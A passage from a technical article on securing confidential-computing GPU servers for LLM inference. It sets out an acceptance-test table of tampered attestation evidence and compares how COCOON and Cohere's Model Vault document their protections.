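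WarpGuard would also miss a change like the one in the Eclypsium demonstration, because altered weights are data and the GPU multiplies them with the same instructions in the same order. WarpGuard's launch record may be its most useful part for a large service. It could work without tracing every kernel, though nobody has measured its overhead separately.

Regularly restarting from the measured image is a cruder defense that already works. Restarts remove malicious code that exists only in memory and limit how long a stolen key remains useful. They don't fix the bug that let the attacker in, so the attacker can return.

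### An acceptance test for the two servers

Before admitting users, the operator should confirm that the service refuses bad evidence and altered data. It should run these tests on its own servers and client software, with invented prompts and a model whose loss would not matter. The VM should run the production image, since a debugging image has different measurements and may skip checks.

First, an ordinary request has to succeed, because a broken server would otherwise appear to pass every test. Each test then changes one thing.

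| Action | Expected refusal | What a pass would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Give the client a GPU report from an earlier session | Client finds the wrong nonce | Client checks signatures but not freshness |
| Give the client a fresh report from a GPU in another server | Report does not match *G* in the CPU quote | Client checks the CPU and GPU separately |
| Offer that report to the verifier program in the VM | Program accepts evidence only from its own GPUs | Operator can choose which reports go into *G* |
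| Swap the VM's public key at the gateway | Key does not match the hash in the report data field | Gateway can read prompts |
| Start one of the eight GPUs outside confidential mode | VM does not set the group to ready, and the broker withholds the model key | A partial result or a status flag is enough |
| Change one bit of a staged block, then replay an earlier block | Tag check fails and the request stops | Data is unauthenticated, or software ignores the error |
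| Offer a server with unencrypted NVLink to a client that requires encryption | Client rejects the server before sending a prompt | Policy treats all GPU protection modes as equal |
| Attach Ben's cache to Ana's request | Tag check fails on the second server | Cache is not tied to its request |
| Reset a GPU while the server holds a valid token | VM stops serving until the whole group passes again | Startup check counts as permanent |
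| Block access to NVIDIA's revocation service | Verifier issues no new result | Verifier treats a missing answer as approval |

The tests with another server's GPU are the easiest to get wrong. The evidence is genuine, so Intel's and NVIDIA's independent verifiers will both approve it, and the client or the software in the VM has to reject the GPU.

With H100s, the NVLink test should exclude the operator's own servers, because Protected PCIe leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext. If the model's owner has accepted this risk, the test should at least confirm that clients with a stricter policy do not connect to those servers.

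When the client refuses, it must do so before sending its prompt. The operator can put a distinctive phrase in each test prompt and confirm that the phrase never reaches the wrong machine.

The same phrase helps to find plaintext in shared pages, a fault that causes no refusal. After an ordinary request, the operator can search shared memory, disks and logs from the host for the phrase and for the token numbers that represent it. Finding either proves that there is a leak, but a search that finds neither doesn't rule one out.

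The operator should repeat the relevant tests after every event that makes evidence stale. No test in the table would detect a CPU quote signed with a stolen key, as in *TEE.fail*, because a client cannot tell it from a genuine one.

### Applying the test to COCOON and Model Vault

COCOON and Model Vault show how far public documentation can answer these questions. COCOON is the network of inference workers that identifies its models by a disk hash. Model Vault is a service from the Canadian AI company Cohere that gives each customer a separate deployment. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere added confidential computing to the service on 16 September 2026.

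In the table, "shown" means the public description is detailed enough for an outsider to check the mechanism. "Claimed" means the provider promises protection without giving that detail, and "undocumented" means the description does not cover the point. The marks for COCOON are based on its GPU guide, which refers to separate guides for TLS and VM images. The marks for Model Vault are based on Cohere's description at launch.

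| Hop or check | COCOON | Model Vault |
|---|---|---|
| Client to VM | Claimed: attested TLS | Claimed: encryption all the way to the VM |
| State of the GPU | Shown: boot script checks nonce, firmware, revocation and mode | Claimed: GPU in confidential mode |
| GPU tied to the VM | Claimed: depends on the measured boot script | Undocumented |
| Staged data between VM and GPU | Undocumented | Claimed: protection between CPU and GPU |
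| GPU to GPU | Not used: one GPU per VM | Claimed: protection on GPU links |
| Model weights | Shown: disk hash that the kernel enforces | Undocumented |
| Server to server | Not used: workers are independent | Undocumented |
| Fresh check after a change | Undocumented | Undocumented |

In theory, COCOON would refuse an old GPU report and a GPU outside confidential mode, because the VM generates a random nonce and does not finish booting if the check fails. Whether it would refuse a swapped public key depends on its TLS design. The NVLink and cache-transfer tests don't apply because COCOON is limited to one GPU. That limit also makes the running example impractical, because the 70-billion-parameter model's weights would take up nearly all the 141 GB on an H200, the GPU on which COCOON has been tested.

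COCOON's guide treats unplugging a GPU as affecting availability but not correctness. This is reasonable if the GPU is only removed. If it is reset or replaced, the claim holds only if the VM checks the GPU again before using it, and the guide describes a check only at boot. The guide also says TDX 2.0 is expected to add NVLink encryption, but Blackwell GPUs, not TDX, perform that encryption.

Cohere makes broader claims for Model Vault. Manoj Govindassamy, its director of serving inference, told Kerner that data stays protected in memory and across CPU and GPU interconnects. For a model that uses several GPUs, the truth of this claim depends on whether they are Hopper or Blackwell chips, which the launch account does not specify.

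Govindassamy also said that every inference returns an attestation report. If the report arrives with the answer, the customer learns about a bad server only after sending it the prompt. Cohere has registered the expected measurements with Intel Trust Authority, which can check the VM when it boots. However, Kerner found it unclear whether verification also happens for each request. A customer would need a valid report, tied to the server's encryption key, before sending the first prompt.

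Cohere plans to publish the full serving stack. Outsiders could then check several of the claims, if they can rebuild the image and match its measurement to a quote. Customers can already test their own client software without touching Cohere's servers. They can save a report from Model Vault, change its nonce or public key, and see whether the software still accepts it.
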